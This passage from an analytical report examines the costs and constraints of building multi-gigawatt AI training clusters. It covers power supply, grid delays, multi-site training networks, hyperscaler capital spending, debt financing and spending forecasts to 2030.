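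The $200 billion covers only hardware. Pilz and colleagues add about $90 billion for the buildings, which brings the total to $290 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Recent prices are higher. The Information reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the loans behind Anthropic's latest expansion, which come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, a 9 GW machine would cost $400–450 billion.

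### The electricity bill and the cost of waiting

Running 9 GW at full load for a year takes 79 TWh. At $80 per megawatt-hour, that costs

9,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 = $6.3 billion

If the owner writes off the $200 billion of hardware evenly over four years, the hardware costs $50 billion a year, eight times as much as the electricity.

Even if electricity became much more expensive, a year's supply would still cost far less than the hardware. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states that the grid operator PJM serves, wholesale prices rose 76% in the year to early 2026, Ostrovsky reports. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame PJM's forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. If the owner's price rose by 76%, the yearly bill would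 be $11 billion, less than a quarter of the hardware cost.

Waiting for power is far more expensive. If the chips arrive six months before the electricity does, they lose $25 billion in value while they sit idle, enough to pay for four years of power. An owner who sees the delay coming can order the chips later, but then loses six months of revenue. So a slow power connection can stop a project, but even a large increase in electricity prices is unlikely to.

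### The case that power is the bottleneck

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint by 2030. No industrial site has ever drawn 9 GW, and the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW. A developer seeking that much power would face slow permits, equipment shortages and perhaps local opposition.

Connecting a site to the grid takes years. In late 2025, Epoch AI reported that requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, so a site on the scale of the 2030 projection would need new lines. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected.

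Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty delivering it. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes some of the delay in delivery to planning rules. Grid planners assume that all large customers will draw their full load at the same time, so they require new lines and substations for a peak that rarely occurs. They also count a site's batteries as additional load on the grid rather than as a way to reduce it.

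Late delivery of capacity by other companies has already led Microsoft to cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This doesn't show whether the delay was in electricity, buildings or chips.

### Ways around the grid

Epoch AI's researchers are more optimistic. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for the chips will also pay for power, and that the power supply will grow in response.

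The quickest way to get power is to generate it on site, usually from gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, whereas a large request for grid power takes about 14 times as long. The extra cost is bearable. If on-site power cost twice as much as grid power (an assumption for illustration), the owner of the 2030 machine would pay an extra $6.3 billion a year, but the machine's hardware loses that much value in less than seven weeks.

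Scale is a bigger problem, because 9 GW is 64 times the size of xAI's first installation and would need major gas pipelines. As of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Most owners treat their turbines as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready. Turbines also pollute the air. In Memphis, researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels near Colossus rose sharply after xAI installed its turbines, some of which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

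Solar panels avoid the fuel and the pollution but need batteries to supply power at night. Ostrovsky notes that today's storage systems run out after a few hours. A site that draws 1 GW through a 14-hour winter night needs 14 GWh of storage, and a 1 GW battery that lasts four hours holds 4 GWh. The owner would have to buy 3.5 times as many batteries or run gas turbines for the other ten hours.

Data centres could also use more of the existing grid's capacity. Utilities build power plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. According to a Duke University study, American grids could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, with the cuts made when demand is highest. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, or partially for longer.

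The Council on Foreign Relations describes two ways for a data centre to cut its demand on the grid. It can switch to batteries or generators on site, or it can postpone computing work or move it to another data centre. The second option is cheaper because it needs no new equipment. For the 2030 machine, losing 22 hours a year would cost about $125 million in hardware value, very little compared with a six-month delay. Few data centres do this yet, and Ostrovsky suspects that more would if it were easy. A cluster in the middle of training is hard to slow down at short notice, and customers expect a finished model to answer at any hour.

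The 76 GW is also spread across the country, so it doesn't provide 9 GW in any one place.

### Training one model at many sites

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could train one model using 10 GW of power spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas-fired power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable would connect them. Together, the sites could perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, the same speed as the machine Pilz and colleagues project for 2030.

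Every site keeps a full copy of the model. At each training step, the sites divide a batch of text, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change based on its share. The sites then exchange their results and apply the combined change, which is small, to every copy. A 100-day run repeats this step about 1.8 million times.

The method works only if the exchange takes little time compared with the processing. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each of which takes 4.8 seconds to process. At 16 bits per parameter, the sites have to exchange about 1.15 × 10^15 bits after every batch. The delay is

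- 0.19 seconds to send the data over a link that carries 6 × 10^15 bits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable;
- 0.024 seconds for light to travel through 4,800 km of fibre.

The total is about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the processing time. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Hardware that loses $50 billion of value a year loses about $700 million in five days, so five extra days would cost the owner more than the network.

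Developers already use smaller versions of this method. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Training over the public internet is much harder because its connections are far slower. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that such projects will match the leading companies' computing power this decade.

The power supply is a weaker part of the plan than the network. The chosen plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks. The Maryland plant with the most to spare produces only 2% of the electricity it could in a year. If a data centre used that capacity all the time, the region would lose its reserve for the hottest days, so the data centre would probably have to shut down then. Epoch AI itself says that these particular plants are unlikely to be available. The developer would also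 need permits in many states. A new training method that required more communication could make the network too slow.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites while they can get enough power there, and to connect several sites once they need more than about 10 GW. If this is right, the limit is how much power a company can get across a continent rather than at a single site.

A government might not need to split the machine across sites. Epoch AI calculates that expanding planned sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 GW each would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's. A national project that could requisition power would probably run short of chips before it ran short of power.

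### What companies spend and what they earn

Figures for AI spending and revenue differ in reliability. Auditors check companies' annual accounts more thoroughly than their quarterly results. Forecasts are only statements of intent, and private AI companies choose which figures to publish.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2025 | $416 billion | Past spending, reported in audited accounts |
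| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | $207 billion | Unaudited company results, via the press |
| The same four companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Largest cloud companies, 2027 | about $1.1 trillion | Analysts' consensus |
| Cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, third quarter of 2026 | $110 billion | Unaudited company results, via the press |
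| Anthropic's revenue, May 2026 | over $47 billion a year | Annualised from a shorter period |
| OpenAI's revenue, February 2026 | over $25 billion a year | Annualised from a shorter period |

The figures for 2025 and 2027 come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Fitzgerald compiled the company forecasts for 2026. The quarterly spending figures come from a Financial Times count reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

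Adding the revenue figures together would count some money twice, because AI companies pass much of their income on to cloud companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some cloud revenue also comes from outside AI.

Epoch AI found from company filings that capital spending at five large companies, the four above and Oracle, had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while cash from operations had grown 23%. It calculated that spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026.

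The four largest companies together spent more than their operations brought in that quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet and Meta began spending more than their operations brought in sooner than their own trends implied. Alphabet's cash flow after investment was negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

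If these companies could spend only what they earn, their budgets would grow 23% a year. If cost-efficiency improved at the chip trend, a factor of 1.49 a year, the computing they could buy would grow by a factor of 1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83 a year, or about 21-fold in five years instead of 98-fold. To increase spending faster, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies as increasingly dependent on outside money.

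### How a company borrows for computing it can't yet afford

Lenders have been willing to fund data centres that cost several times what a company earns in a year. Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the expansion.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid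 last.

Another $15.2 billion in loans is paying for buildings at five sites, and Google is guaranteeing part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, because lenders supplied these sums before Anthropic had most of its revenue.

The evidence is weaker that companies can finance the larger sums to come. The companies behind the chip deal want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028, which would cost about $690 billion at the same price per gigawatt. The guarantees also work best when only one customer fails. If demand for AI fell generally, AI companies would struggle to pay, used chips would lose value and Broadcom would sell fewer new ones, all at once.

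Shareholders already seem less patient than lenders. After the companies reported their results in October 2026, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) links the falls in market value to weaker growth in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for AI. The companies largely kept their plans anyway, and Alphabet said its spending would rise significantly in 2027.

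### Forecasts of a slowdown

Analysts expect spending to almost stop growing after 2027. In the consensus forecast that Vanguard charts, spending rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If chips take a constant share of that money and cost-efficiency improves 1.49-fold a year, companies will buy 7 or 8 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026. If their purchases instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate for AI chip sales, they would buy 39 times as much.

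Such forecasts have a poor recent record. The consensus for 2026 rose by about half between January and July, from about $485 billion to $730 billion, The Next Web (2026) reports. Analysts' flat forecast for 2028 to 2030 may therefore reflect caution more than knowledge.

Revenue at the three cloud businesses in the table is also growing quickly, and was at least 50% higher than a year earlier. If that growth continued for two years, their revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year, close to the spending that analysts expect. They would need that much to cover the cost of replacing chips that wear out or become obsolete. A company that spends the same amount every year on equipment that lasts five years eventually writes off that amount every year, so spending $1.1 trillion a year would eventually add about $1.1 trillion to yearly costs.

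Epoch AI argued in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind that growth could continue to 2030, and that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the largest models would be justified if AI automated a large part of the economy's work. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

The recent growth in capital spending of 70% a year almost certainly can't last until 2030 without such an economic change. At that rate, the four companies' spending would rise from $740 billion in 2026 to about $6 trillion in 2030, equal to a fifth of the present American economy. Epoch AI makes a similar point about attempts to speed up chip production, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

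But the largest machine can keep growing for a while after total spending levels off, if its owner puts more of the budget into one project. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. Two years of spending at that rate would pay for the $290 billion machine and its buildings. It would also roughly cover the same machine at recent prices, though with little or nothing left for other customers. If the trend continued for two more years, the hardware would cost about $720 billion in 2032, as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on everything in 2026.
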